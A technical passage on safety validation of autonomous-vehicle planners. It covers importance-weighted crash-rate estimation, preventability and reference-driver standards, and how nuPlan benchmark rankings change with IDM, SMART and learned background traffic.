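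If the tester does know how often the test produces each behaviour, importance weights can recover the crash rate. The weight of a run x is W(x) = P(x)/q(x), where P is its probability in natural traffic and q its probability in the test. For n runs, the estimate is

P(crash) ≈ (1/n) Σ 1{crash in xᵢ} · W(xᵢ).

Suppose a car cuts in sharply in 1 of every 10,000 encounters on real roads, and the tester makes it do so in 1 of every 10. Each run with a cut-in then has a weight of 0.0001/0.1 = 0.001. If 10,000 runs include 1,000 cut-ins, and 20 of those cause crashes, the estimated crash rate is 20 × 0.001/10,000, or 2 per million encounters. Dividing 20 by 10,000 without weights would give a rate a thousand times too high. If the tester left cut-ins at their natural frequency, there would be about one crash in every 500,000 encounters.

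Each of the 9,000 runs without a cut-in has a weight of 0.9999/0.9 = 1.11. None of them ended in a crash, so they add nothing to the estimate, but a single crash among them would have raised it from 2 to 113 in a million. Even with no crashes, 9,000 runs can't rule out a rate of 300 in a million for crashes of other kinds. The test therefore gives a good estimate of the rate of crashes that follow a cut-in, but a very poor estimate of the overall crash rate.

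### Training traffic to produce informative crashes

A tester can choose one manoeuvre and its frequency by hand, but real traffic includes many manoeuvres. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to decide when a background vehicle should do something dangerous.

Every 0.1 s, each vehicle on the simulated highway can change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. It normally chooses according to probabilities based on recordings of real drivers. When the situation becomes critical, a separate formula identifies the vehicle that poses the greatest risk and its most dangerous manoeuvre. The network sets only the probability, from 0.1% to 99.9%, that this vehicle carries out the manoeuvre. The other vehicles continue to follow the natural probabilities. The program can calculate the weight of every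 run from the natural probability of the manoeuvre and the one the network set.

The network's reward is zero for a run without a crash. For a run with a crash, the reward is the negative product of two weights, one for the policy in training and one for the policy that collected the data. Crashes with large weights make the estimate unstable, so training reduces those weights by making such crashes more common in the test.

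Nearly all moments on a highway are uneventful, and learning from all of them would obscure the useful information. Feng and colleagues therefore trained only on the steps in which some manoeuvre would noticeably change the chance of a crash. In their basic experiment, 400 m of driving on a two-lane highway, this left out 99.78% of the steps. Without this change, standard reinforcement learning made no progress even on a simpler task, in which the background cars only had to cause as many crashes as possible.

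The table shows how many tests were needed before the 90% confidence interval extended no more than 30% either side of the estimate.

| Test | Natural traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m, two lanes | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| 25 km, three lanes | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
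| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

To check for bias, Feng and colleagues also simulated 234 million tests, each 400 metres long, in natural traffic. The weighted results from the trained traffic matched the natural-traffic results on crash rates, crash types and the difference in speed at impact, within the precision of the estimates. The same trained traffic worked for a second driving model without retraining, and again made testing about a thousand times faster.

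On the tracks, a real Lincoln MKZ drove among virtual cars that the researchers inserted into its sensor data. They replaced the natural traffic with a simpler model based on randomised versions of the IDM and MOBIL. The estimated crash rates therefore apply to that simplified traffic, not to Michigan's roads. The larger speed-ups also aren't directly comparable with those from the simulations.

### When the weights become unreliable

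Weights can't correct for crashes that the test never produces. The estimate is unbiased only if q(x) is above zero for every run that could happen naturally and end in a crash. If the simulated cars never reverse out of a driveway, the estimate will leave out crashes that involve a car doing so.

Training can create the same problem. When Feng and colleagues let the network learn from data it had collected itself, the test underestimated the crash rate. If the network never tries a dangerous manoeuvre, its data won't include the crash that follows. It can also learn to avoid crashes with large weights, because they reduce its reward. Feng and colleagues solved this by collecting the data with a fixed policy that tried the dangerous manoeuvre 1% of the time.

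An error in P changes the estimate by the same factor. If sharp cut-ins happen in 3 of every 10,000 encounters rather than 1, the estimate of 2 in a million should have been 6 in a million. If the true frequency is 1 in 10,000, a recording of 100,000 encounters would contain about ten sharp cut-ins, but chance could easily make the count 5 or 15.

The weights can also differ so much that a few runs dominate the result. A run's weight is the product of the ratios for all its decisions. If an adversary alters 20 decisions and each one halves or doubles the weight, the possible weights range from about one millionth to one million. Feng and colleagues limited this spread by altering the decisions of only selected vehicles at selected moments. Even so, crashes became about 20,000 times as common in their basic experiment, while the number of tests needed fell only 2,100-fold. With equal weights,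 about 30 crashes would have given the required precision, but the 91,000 tests needed to reach it contained nearly 300.

A low effective number of crashes, (ΣW)²/ΣW², where W is each crash's weight, is a useful sign that a few crashes dominate the estimate. For 20 crashes with a weight of 0.001 each, the effective number is 20. Adding one crash with a weight of 1.11 lowers it to about 1, because that crash then accounts for nearly the whole estimate.

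### Could the planner have avoided it?

An adversary with enough freedom can make any planner crash. In one run of Feng and colleagues' crash-causing task, a car cut in front of the ego vehicle, another moved across from behind on the left, and a third accelerated on the right. Together they boxed it in until it crashed. A skilled human driver might well have crashed too, so this collision alone is no reason to change the planner.

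The quickest remedy is to discard collisions in which the other agent first appears within the ego vehicle's stopping distance. Suppose the ego vehicle passes a parked lorry at 15 m/s, takes 0.5 s to react and can brake at 8 m/s². It needs about 22 m to stop, so if a pedestrian steps out from behind the lorry 15 m ahead, this filter discards the collision. But at 10 m/s the vehicle would have needed only about 11 m. The filter therefore hides the planner's fault, which was to pass the lorry too fast.

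The filter also hides how hard the planner braked. It discards the collision whether the planner reacts on time and hits the pedestrian at about 10 m/s, or never brakes and hits them at 15 m/s, which is much more likely to be fatal.

A more thorough check searches for any manoeuvre that would have prevented the crash, including swerving. The search must start when the danger becomes visible. Otherwise, a program with access to the adversary's future movements can move the ego vehicle out of the way before the adversary has done anything unusual, and almost every crash looks avoidable.

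*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) reports failure rates for two learned planners, using only scenarios in which failure was avoidable. A failure is a collision that is the planner's fault or a departure from the drivable area. On CommonRoad, a planning benchmark, Flow Planner failed in 18% of the scenarios, against 4% in the comparison runs, and Diffusion Planner failed in 13%, against 3%. In one group of scenarios, where an adversary brakes and the planner must also brake once it can observe this, Flow Planner failed in 58%, against 9%, and Diffusion Planner in 15%, against 2%. These planners have faults that the objection doesn't account for.

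But a check that starts when the danger becomes visible can discard crashes that the planner could have avoided by acting earlier. Suppose the ego vehicle is following 5 m behind another car, both at 10 m/s, and the car ahead brakes as hard as it can. If the planner takes 0.75 s to respond and then brakes equally hard, it needs a gap of 7.5 m to avoid a crash. With other cars on both sides, no manoeuvre can prevent the crash, so the check discards it, even though the planner was following too closely. Starting the check five seconds earlier would reveal this mistake, because the planner would still have had time to drop back.

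The check can also fail because its search is incomplete. If it tests only braking, it will discard a crash that the planner could have avoided by changing lanes.

### Comparison with a careful driver

A different standard compares the planner with a reference driver, a model of a good human driver. The tester puts this model in the same situation and holds the planner responsible only for crashes that the model avoids.

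*UN Regulation No. 157*, from the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, applies this idea to systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways. It classes critical scenarios as preventable or unpreventable according to the simulated performance of "a competent and careful human driver", and offers two models as guidance. In the first, the driver notices a cut-in once the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The driver takes 0.4 s to evaluate the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. Braking reaches its full strength of 0.774 g, or 7.6 m/s², 0.6 s later. The driver brakes only if the time to collision is under two seconds.

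Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 60 km/h and a car at 40 km/h cuts in. The gap shrinks by 6.4 m before the reference driver starts to brake and by another 3.6 m before the speeds match, so a collision from any gap shorter than 10 m counts as unpreventable. An automated system that starts braking after 0.3 s needs only 5.3 m. If a software fault makes it crash from a gap of 8 m, the crash still counts as unpreventable. UNECE acknowledges that an automated system may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not.

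The first model may not even be as good as an ordinary driver. *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which a car cut in and the human driver braked in time. If the driver had not reacted, 24 would have ended in a crash. The first model usually braked later than the human driver, by a median of 0.5 s, and crashed in three cases. In all three, the other car was moving sideways quickly, but the model's reaction time does not depend on how suddenly the danger appears. A planner would therefore be excused for crashing in those three situations, although the human drivers avoided a collision.

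The second model predicts where the other car is going and can brake gently in advance. It avoided every crash but usually braked earlier than the human drivers, by a median of 0.7 s, and once braked for a car two lanes away. The model could therefore make a planner responsible for crashes that a careful person couldn't have prevented. Olleja and colleagues think their drivers were probably no more careful than average, which makes the first model's results look even worse. Their sample excludes drivers who steered out of danger and covers only cut-ins.

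*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022) describes how Waymo uses a reference driver called NIEON ("non-impaired, with eyes on the conflict") in tests where another road user does something surprising. NIEON's response time comes from data on attentive human drivers and is shorter when the danger develops more suddenly. The program simulates NIEON braking, swerving left and swerving right, and keeps the best result, although a person would have to choose without knowing how each would end. In reconstructions of fatal crashes, NIEON prevented 84% of the serious injury risk when it was the one responding to the conflict.

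Waymo requires its software to do at least as well as NIEON on both collisions and serious injuries within each group of similar scenarios. It doesn't require this in every scenario, which Kusano and colleagues consider impractical. For example, if NIEON crashes in 10 of 100 cut-ins and the planner crashes in 8, the planner passes on collisions, even when NIEON handled 5 of those 8 scenarios safely. Those five crashes are the most likely to reveal a fault, but a developer who looks only at the totals will miss them.

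The tests also concentrate on scenarios of medium difficulty, because a scenario in which NIEON always or never avoids a collision doesn't help distinguish good performance from bad. A planner with a software fault might crash in an easy scenario, and Waymo relies on other kinds of testing to find such faults. The scenarios aren't weighted by how often they occur, so the results are not an estimate of Waymo's crash rate.

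### Who caused the crash?

The last filter counts only collisions that are the planner's fault. nuPlan applies it by setting the score to zero for at-fault collisions. This filter needs no simulated driver and removes many crashes in which an adversary rammed the ego vehicle.

A planner may be able to avoid a crash that is someone else's fault, though. If a cyclist rides through a red light and the planner could see the cyclist for three seconds but never braked, the cyclist is at fault, and the planner also has a serious problem. A rule based on right of way would discard this crash, while a comparison with a careful driver would keep it.

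Rules based on the point of impact have a different weakness, because they can exclude crashes that the planner causes. Waymo's collision count leaves out collisions that don't involve the front of its vehicle or that happen while the vehicle is stationary. Kusano and colleagues argue that this doesn't affect the comparison with NIEON, the reference driver, because NIEON would have been hit as well. That may not hold if the planner and NIEON respond differently. Suppose a car cuts in, and NIEON brakes in its lane and avoids a collision, while the planner swerves into the next lane and a car there hits it from behind. The count would exclude this crash, even though the planner caused it and NIEON avoided it.

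Waymo's separate count of serious injuries has no such exclusion and could catch a severe impact of this kind. But Kusano and colleagues leave out later conflicts with road users who weren't in the original one, because simulating them would require a model of how those people behave. A tester who has such a model can let the simulation continue after the swerve. It also helps to label excluded crashes with the reason instead of deleting them. If a new version of the planner has three times as many rear-end collisions that aren't its fault as the previous version, it has probably started braking for no reason.

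## How planner scores change when only the agents are changed

A planner's score depends partly on the traffic around it. To measure how much, a tester can keep the planner, scenes and scoring the same and change only the agents. nuPlan makes this easy because it can run the same scene with replayed recordings, IDM cars or learned agents.

### Replay against IDM traffic

On Val14, the set of about 1,100 nuPlan scenes, PDM-Closed scores 92.84 with replayed traffic and 92.12 with IDM cars, according to *Driving is a Game*. Diffusion Planner, a learned planner, scores 89.87 with replayed traffic and 82.80 with IDM cars. Switching from replayed traffic to IDM cars widens PDM-Closed's lead from about 3 points to about 9.

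In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) ran several planners themselves under the same settings and also reported two parts of the score. Each cell in the table below gives the result with replay, then with IDM cars. In the collision column, 100 means the planner never caused a collision.

| What drives the ego vehicle | Score | Collisions | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed (rules) | 92.8 → 92.1 | 98.1 → 97.9 | 92.1 → 90.3 |
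| CaRL (reinforcement learning) | 91.3 → 90.6 | 97.4 → 97.1 | 94.4 → 91.3 |
| PLUTO (imitation and rules) | 92.6 → 89.7 | 97.9 → 97.1 | 93.0 → 86.1 |
| Diffusion Planner (imitation) | 89.6 → 82.7 | 95.9 → 93.1 | 94.2 → 85.9 |
| PlanTF (imitation) | 84.6 → 76.1 | 94.2 → 95.2 | 90.7 → 77.2 |
| The human driver's recorded path | 93.5 → 80.3 | 98.8 → 85.6 | 99.0 → 99.0 |

Among IDM cars, the imitation planners lose mainly progress. PlanTF's progress falls by 13.5 points, although it causes slightly fewer collisions. PDM-Closed and CaRL lose only 2 to 3 points of progress in the same traffic, so slow traffic can't be the whole explanation. Jaeger and colleagues suggest that imitation planners have difficulty adapting to IDM cars because they learn from recorded traffic. CaRL learned by driving in nuPlan's closed-loop simulation, and Hagedorn and colleagues say the other cars there were IDM cars,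 so its steady score may partly reflect familiarity with them.

Rules seem to reduce how far a learned planner's score falls when the agents change. PLUTO loses 3 points when a rule-based check is applied to its learned paths. *MDG* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) lists PLUTO without the check, and its score falls by nearly 11 points, from 88.89 to 78.11.

### SMART in place of the IDM

Hagedorn and colleagues replaced the IDM cars with SMART, which controlled all the background vehicles. They tested 13 planners and the recorded human path on 1,090 of the Val14 scenes and on Test14-hard, a set of 280 difficult scenes. Hybrid planners combine a learned component with rules.

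| What drives the ego vehicle | Type | Val14, IDM → SMART | Test14-hard, IDM → SMART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL | Reinforcement learning | 93 → 90 | 85 → 82 |
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 93 → 89 | 76 → 74 |
| Plain IDM planner | Rules | 77 → 77 | 62 → 55 |
| PDM-Hybrid | Hybrid | 93 → 89 | 76 → 72 |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 87 → 84 | 76 → 69 |
| GameFormer | Hybrid | 82 → 78 | 70 → 62 |
| DTPP | Hybrid | 64 → 62 | 47 → 47 |
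| Diffusion Planner | Imitation | 83 → 78 | 68 → 63 |
| PlanTF | Imitation | 77 → 72 | 59 → 58 |
| PlanCNN | Imitation | 70 → 65 | 58 → 51 |
| GC-PGP | Imitation | 56 → 50 | 43 → 41 |
| PDM-Open | Imitation | 55 → 53 | 37 → 38 |
| UrbanDriver | Imitation | 51 → 43 | 41 → 38 |
| Recorded human path | – | 80 → 76 | 69 → 64 |

On Val14, every planner except the plain IDM planner scores lower when SMART cars replace IDM cars. Hagedorn and colleagues explain that IDM cars leave large gaps and yield early, which makes planners look better than they are. SMART's mistakes could also lower the scores. Hagedorn and colleagues give the example of a SMART car that turns right and then stops at the side of the road. They count this as versatile behaviour, but a learned model can also stop a car for no reason, and the scores don't distinguish versatile behaviour from such errors.

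On Val14, the imitation planners lose 5.2 points on average, the hybrids 3.3 and the rule-based planners 2.0. On Test14-hard, the imitation planners lose 2.8 points and the rule-based planners 4.5. Hagedorn and colleagues conclude that imitation planners get worse in simple scenes and rule-based planners in hard ones. The conclusion about rule-based planners depends on the plain IDM planner, which loses 7 points on Test14-hard. PDM-Closed, the only other rule-based planner, loses 2, less than the imitation planners' average.

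They also conclude that IDM traffic distorts rankings, but their table shows little reordering. Of the 78 pairs among the thirteen planners, only GC-PGP and PDM-Open swap places on Val14, and only two pairs do on Test14-hard. CaRL leads Test14-hard by 8 points with SMART and by 9 with the IDM.

Scores change more in some kinds of scene than they do on average. When the ego vehicle follows another car, the 13 planners lose an average of 11 points, and PlanTF loses 35. In lane-change scenes, ten of the 13 gain points, but the average gain is only 1.5. Gains this small may be due to chance, because Val14 has at most 100 scenes of each kind, and a single scene that goes from zero to full marks adds at least a point.

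The plain IDM planner benefits most, gaining 9 points in lane changes and 12 at pick-up and drop-off areas. Unlike an IDM car, a SMART car can make room for a planner that doesn't account for cars beside it. The plain IDM planner's total score stays at 77 because, among SMART cars, its collision score improves by 3.9 points while its progress score falls by 3.4.

### Lane changes in heavy traffic

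Hagedorn and colleagues also used 30 lane-change scenes from interPlan, a benchmark whose developers add vehicles to recorded scenes to make them harder. Ten scenes have light traffic, ten medium and ten heavy. The table gives some of the scores with IDM cars and then with SMART agents.

| Planner | Light | Medium | Heavy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 61 → 62 | 62 → 54 | 62 → 46 |
| CaRL | 63 → 69 | 38 → 49 | 66 → 29 |
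| DTPP | 65 → 58 | 66 → 56 | 73 → 24 |
| PlanCNN | 46 → 56 | 68 → 12 | 61 → 0 |
| GC-PGP | 27 → 35 | 17 → 10 | 61 → 0 |
| PlanTF | 50 → 34 | 41 → 37 | 74 → 42 |
| Diffusion Planner | 40 → 21 | 21 → 40 | 16 → 27 |

Several learned planners fail abruptly. PlanCNN scores 56 in light SMART traffic but zero in heavy traffic, meaning it had a major failure in all ten scenes. It scores 61 in the same scenes with IDM cars, so a tester who used only the IDM would have missed the problem. CaRL, the best planner on the other two sets, loses 37 points in heavy traffic when SMART replaces the cars it trained with.

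PDM-Closed's score falls more gradually. Hagedorn and colleagues note that rule-based and hybrid planners often stay in their lane when the gaps close. This avoids a collision, but the planner doesn't perform the manoeuvre the scene is meant to test.

Diffusion Planner scores higher in heavy SMART traffic than in light, which doesn't fit Hagedorn and colleagues' claim that all learned planners degrade abruptly at their limits. With ten scenes per cell, one complete success or failure moves a score by 10 points, so only the largest differences mean much.

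*Driving is a Game* shows a clearer change of ranking between two closely related planners. SPDM extends PDM-Closed with lane changes and predicts that other cars will keep their speed. BIBeR takes SPDM's candidate paths and repeatedly works out how the other drivers would respond to each one and how the ego vehicle should respond to them. On the 30 interPlan scenes, SPDM scores higher when IDM controls the other cars (84.1 to 81.2), but BIBeR scores higher when SMART controls them (70.0 to 63.4).

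This is probably because reasoning about other drivers' reactions only helps if they react as expected, and IDM cars in the next lane don't. *Driving is a Game* also reports that a constant-speed prediction is more accurate than a learned one over the next 0.1 s, and that its relative advantage is larger with IDM cars than with SMART. SPDM's simple assumption therefore suits IDM traffic. On Val14, where most scenes are routine, SPDM stays ahead with both kinds of traffic.

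### nuPlan-R's learned traffic

Peng and colleagues tested planners in nuPlan-R, where a diffusion model controls a few elected vehicles and the others replay their recordings.

The nuPlan-R paper first checks whether its simulated traffic resembles the recordings, with Diffusion Planner driving the ego vehicle on Test14-hard. The distribution of times to collision differed from the recorded one by 0.015 in nuPlan-R and 0.062 with the IDM, where zero means the distributions are identical. The variety of the vehicles' paths scored 0.987 in nuPlan-R, 0.988 in replay and 0.841 with the IDM. The ego vehicle's collision rate was 1.45% in nuPlan-R and 2.33% among IDM cars. Some of the resemblance to recorded traffic is automatic, because most of nuPlan-R's vehicles replay recordings.

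Peng and colleagues then compared planner scores on Test14-hard and on Test14-random, which contains randomly chosen scenes of the same 14 types.

| What drives the ego vehicle | Test14-random, IDM → nuPlan-R | Test14-hard, IDM → nuPlan-R |
|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 91.64 → 90.62 | 75.19 → 67.33 |
| Plain IDM planner | 72.42 → 70.75 | 62.26 → 57.49 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.21 → 88.46 | 68.83 → 75.70 |
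| PlanTF | 78.86 → 84.98 | 60.34 → 73.41 |
| RasterModel (imitation) | 68.64 → 66.28 | 52.44 → 51.12 |
| Recorded human path | 75.86 → 94.25 | 68.80 → 85.85 |

PDM-Closed still leads on Test14-random, but the top of the ranking changes on Test14-hard, where Diffusion Planner is first and PlanTF second. Peng and colleagues conclude that rule-based planners had been exploiting the simple IDM cars and that their benchmark is fairer to learned planners. Four of the five learned planners they tested score higher on both sets, while the fifth, RasterModel, scores lower on both.

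PlanTF overtakes PDM-Closed by doing well on all the core measures in more scenes, not by avoiding more disasters. In nuPlan-R's version of Test14-hard, PlanTF scores above 0.5 on every core measure, such as safety, comfort and efficiency, in 67% of scenes, compared with 47% for PDM-Closed. But PDM-Closed gets a score above zero in 80.9% of scenes and PlanTF in 79.4%, a difference of about four scenes. A tester who cares mainly about crashes would therefore see hardly any difference between the two.

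### The driver who can't respond

The recorded human path's score changes more than most planners' scores do. In Jaeger and colleagues' results for Val14, replacing replayed cars with IDM cars lowers both its total score and its collision score by 13.2 points. Nearly all the loss therefore comes from new collisions that count as the human driver's fault, even though the path was recorded from real driving.

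Suppose the ego vehicle crosses a junction after three seconds. In the recording, a driver on the side road was 30 m away and slowed to an average of 6 m/s, arriving two seconds after the ego vehicle. If an IDM car replaces that driver and doesn't react to the ego vehicle in time, it continues at 10 m/s and arrives at the same moment as the ego vehicle. A planner could brake in response, but an ego vehicle replaying its recorded path could not.

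The result shows that IDM cars often leave less room than real drivers did. But the recorded path's score is not a measure of how realistic the traffic is. The path scores 94 on Val14 with replayed cars, even though they don't react to anything. Its 94.25 in nuPlan-R, on a different set, may be high because most cars there are also where the recording put them.

The recorded path scores only 76 on Val14 when SMART controls the other cars, compared with 80 when the IDM does. Yet SMART cars stay much closer to the recordings, at an average distance of 0.75 m over eight seconds, and score 0.76 for realism in Waymo's challenge, against 0.62 for the IDM. The recorded path could score low even in perfectly realistic traffic. If two cars reach a junction together and the other driver waited in the recording, a realistic model might let that driver go first in half the runs. A person would then wait,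 but a car following the recorded path would drive on.

### Why the two studies disagree

PlanTF's score on Test14-hard falls by 1 point when SMART replaces the IDM, but rises by 13 when nuPlan-R's traffic replaces it. Diffusion Planner loses 5 points in one study and gains 7 in the other. Four differences between the studies might explain these opposite results, but nobody has tested any of them directly.

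Different scenes are not the main cause. Val14 and Test14-random contain different scenes, but both studies also used Test14-hard, where their scores with IDM agents agree to within about a point for PDM-Closed, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner.

The replayed cars in nuPlan-R are a more promising explanation. *Driving is a Game* gives scores on Test14-hard with ordinary replay, which makes a comparison of all four kinds of traffic possible:

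| Planner | IDM | SMART | nuPlan-R | Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | 75 | 74 | 67 | 65 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 76 | 72 | 67 | 66 |
| Diffusion Planner | 69 | 63 | 76 | 76 |
| PlanTF | 60 | 58 | 73 | 70 |
| GC-PGP | 43 | 41 | 46 | 43 |

For these planners, the nuPlan-R scores differ from the replay scores by 2 points on average and from the IDM scores by 8. The first four planners also rank in the same order in nuPlan-R as in replay. On Test14-random, PDM-Closed, Diffusion Planner and PlanTF each score within a point of their replay results in nuPlan-R. Much of what Peng and colleagues attribute to learned agents may therefore come from replay, which suits planners that learned to imitate the recorded drivers.

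This evidence is indirect because the scores come from separate papers and Peng and colleagues don't publish how many vehicles their model controls. The similarity could also mean that their model predicts real drivers very well, but SMART follows the recordings closely too, and its results are very different from replay's.

Hagedorn and colleagues used only SMART's most probable moves, which could also have left some cars stuck. Suppose a waiting car has a 30% probability of setting off in each half-second. It would set off in less than two seconds on average if the simulator sampled moves according to their probabilities, but it would never set off if the simulator always took the most probable move. Stuck cars could explain some of the large losses in scenes where the ego vehicle follows another car, although Hagedorn and colleagues don't report how often cars got stuck.

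Diffusion Planner might also benefit from nuPlan-R because a similar kind of model drives the cars around it. This can't be the main reason for the learned planners' gains, since PlanTF isn't a diffusion model and gains nearly twice as much.

### A test set built from one planner's failures

PDM-Closed's fall in nuPlan-R needs separate caution because Test14-hard is biased against PDM-Closed. The benchmark's developers ran this planner on 100 scenes of each of 14 types and kept the 20 of each type in which it scored lowest.

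Suppose two planners each fail in 20 of 100 scenes, independently. If the tester keeps only the 20 scenes in which planner A failed, A scores zero on the new set, while planner B fails in about four of them and scores about 80. Comparisons on Test14-hard are biased in this way against PDM-Closed, and also against PDM-Hybrid, which drives almost identically.

The selection can also distort comparisons between kinds of traffic. If a quarter of A's failures depended on the exact position of another car, A's score would rise from zero to 25 in any new traffic, even if that traffic was no easier.

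PDM-Closed's results fit this pattern. Its scores with replay and IDM cars differ by less than 2 points on Val14 and Test14-random, but on Test14-hard it scores 65 with replay cars and 75 with IDM cars. We would expect this gap if the developers selected the Test14-hard scenes in replayed traffic. nuPlan-R, which keeps most of the replayed cars, would then preserve many of the situations in which PDM-Closed failed. This could explain much of PDM-Closed's fall from 75 to 67, but not PlanTF's gain.

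Changing the scenes can reverse a ranking even when the agents stay the same. Diffusion Planner beats PDM-Closed on Test14-hard with replay, but it scores 24 to PDM-Closed's 53 in the roadwork scenes that *Dash2Sim* (2026) reconstructs from dashcam videos.

### An experiment that would settle the disagreement

The two studies changed both the traffic model and the number of vehicles it controls. To separate their effects, a tester could run SMART on only the vehicles that nuPlan-R selects, with the rest replayed, and run nuPlan-R's diffusion model on all the vehicles. With the two existing set-ups, this would give four kinds of traffic for the same planners and scenes.

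If the learned planners gain whenever most cars replay and lose whenever all the cars are learned, replay is the cause. If they gain with the diffusion model and lose with SMART in both setups, the cause is some difference between the models. Repeating the SMART runs with randomly drawn moves, which Hagedorn and colleagues' program already supports, would show how much choosing the most probable move affects the scores. The scenes should come from a random sample, so that no planner's past failures determine the result.

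This experiment would explain the disagreement, but it wouldn't show which traffic ranks planners correctly. To find that out, somebody has to compare the rankings with how well the planners drive among real people.

### Do simulated rankings hold on real roads?

Neither study makes that comparison. Hagedorn and colleagues say SMART narrows the gap between simulation and reality, but their evidence is that cars driven by SMART resemble recorded ones. Jaeger and colleagues write that planners such as CaRL have yet to be shown to transfer to real cars. Cao and colleagues checked NAVSIM v2 against nuPlan's closed-loop score, so any bias in nuPlan's traffic could carry over.

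The closest evidence from real cars comes from *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). It used recordings of real drives by one driving policy, at 138 intersections and on 75 stretches of curvy road, and simulated the same scenes with the same policy. The correlation between real and simulated values was above 0.9 for both the smallest distance to another vehicle and the average distance from the centre of the lane.

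A correlation this high lets a tester replace some real driving with simulation. Let n be the number of scenes with both a real and a simulated result, k the number of extra simulated scenes, and ρ the correlation. Using the simulated results to correct the real average reduces the variance of the estimate by a share of

ρ² × k/(k + n).

For the smallest distance at intersections, ρ was 0.995, n was 138 and k was 781, so the formula gives a reduction of 84%. Luo and colleagues measured 83% and calculated that without the simulator they would have needed 807 real drives instead of 138.

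Their result concerns one policy across many scenes, so it doesn't show that a simulator can rank planners. Suppose a simulator adds 1 m to all of planner A's gaps and takes 1 m off all of planner B's. The simulated and real gaps correlate perfectly for each planner. But if B really keeps 1 m further away from other cars than A does, A keeps 1 m further away than B in the simulator. The simulated car in *Sim2Val* also probably drove much as it had on the road, so the other road users had little reason to behave differently. Correlations can also be low. In a test with a four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between its simulated and real errors in following speed commands.

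*Planner-Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation* (2026) describes an experiment in which Kadian and colleagues ran nine navigation models on a small robot, both in a laboratory and in a simulated scan of the same room. The correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18, and nine of the 36 pairs of models ranked in the opposite order. After the researchers tuned the simulator's parameters, the correlation rose to 0.844. The experiment shows that a simulator can get a ranking badly wrong if nobody has checked it against reality. The laboratory had no traffic, so the results can't show which traffic model is best, but the design is a useful template for testing planners.

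*Beyond the Benchmark* (2026) checks a different part of the simulation, the camera images. It adapts published driving models to real vehicles and tests them with generated images. The models made the same stop-or-go decision on real and generated images in 99.0% of frames. The other road users in these simulations follow their recorded paths, so the result supports using the generated images but doesn't show whether simulated traffic is realistic.

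Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, reviewed 235 studies of the differences between simulated and real driving. They distinguish false confidence, when a simulator fails to expose a real fault, from false alarms, when it produces failures that don't happen in reality. About three-quarters of the studies propose ways to reduce the differences, and 94% report some measurement or validation. But only 61 use measures from more than one of four groups: sensor data, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes. Lambertenghi and colleagues stress that realistic content alone doesn't show that a simulated test and a real one would give the same verdict.

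On Test14-hard, PDM-Closed scores higher than Diffusion Planner with IDM cars and with SMART, but lower with nuPlan-R and with replay. As a small first check of these traffic models against real driving, a tester could recreate some scenes of this kind on a closed track, with people driving the other cars, and run both planners through them many times. Whichever planner did better, the result would count against the two kinds of traffic that gave the opposite ranking.

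## Combining agent types in one test programme

A tester who doesn't know which traffic model ranks planners correctly can use each kind of agent for the task it suits and check whether the results agree. Because computing time is limited, the tester has to decide in advance how to divide it among finding faults, estimating how often they occur and ranking planners.

### A left turn across traffic

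Suppose a company wants to compare a new version of its planner with the current one at a junction with no green arrow for left turns, in a country that drives on the right. The ego vehicle waits at the line to turn left across the oncoming lane. Once it sets off, it enters that lane after 2 s and leaves it after 4 s. Oncoming cars travel at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. The gap is the time the next oncoming car needs to reach the crossing point at its present speed.

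If the ego vehicle sets off with a gap of 5 s, the oncoming driver doesn't have to do anything. With a gap of 3 s, the driver is 42 m away and has to arrive at least a second later than planned, which means braking at 3.1 m/s² after a reaction time of one second. With a gap of 2.5 s, the driver has to brake at 4.7 m/s². A replayed car would hit the ego vehicle at either of the two shorter gaps, while a learned driver might brake in time.

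The tester counts a turn as successful if the ego vehicle completes it within a minute without causing a collision, and also logs how hard the other drivers brake. The company can afford 20,000 runs, which the tester divides like this:

| Purpose | Background agents | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding faults | Scripted, one run for each of 300 starting situations | 300 |
| Finding faults | Random | 1,700 |
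| Finding faults | Adversarial | 4,000 |
| Estimating the collision rate | Learned, with moves drawn at random | 8,000 |
| Ranking the two planners | Four kinds of traffic, with 500 scenes each | 4,000 |
| Following up failures | Depends on the failure | 2,000 |

The scripted runs come first because they take little compute and are easy to repeat. They might show, for example, that the new planner pulls out whenever the gap is longer than 2.8 s. The random runs test for software crashes and impossible paths. In the adversarial runs, the oncoming driver may speed up or slow down, but no more sharply than recorded drivers do.

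One collision that the planner could have avoided is enough to show that it has a fault, but a search that finds no such collision in 4,000 runs doesn't rule out faults. To check whether the search can detect faults, the tester can plant one in a copy of the planner, for instance by making it ignore cars more than 40 m away. If the search misses the planted fault, a clean result for the real planner is weak evidence that it is safe.

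### What 8,000 runs can establish about the rate

For the collision rate, the tester uses learned drivers, after comparing their behaviour with recordings from similar junctions.

Suppose one oncoming driver in 100 is speeding. The tester runs 1,000 turns with speeding drivers and 7,000 with the rest, then combines the two rates:

P(collision) = 0.01 × P(collision | speeding) + 0.99 × P(collision | not speeding).

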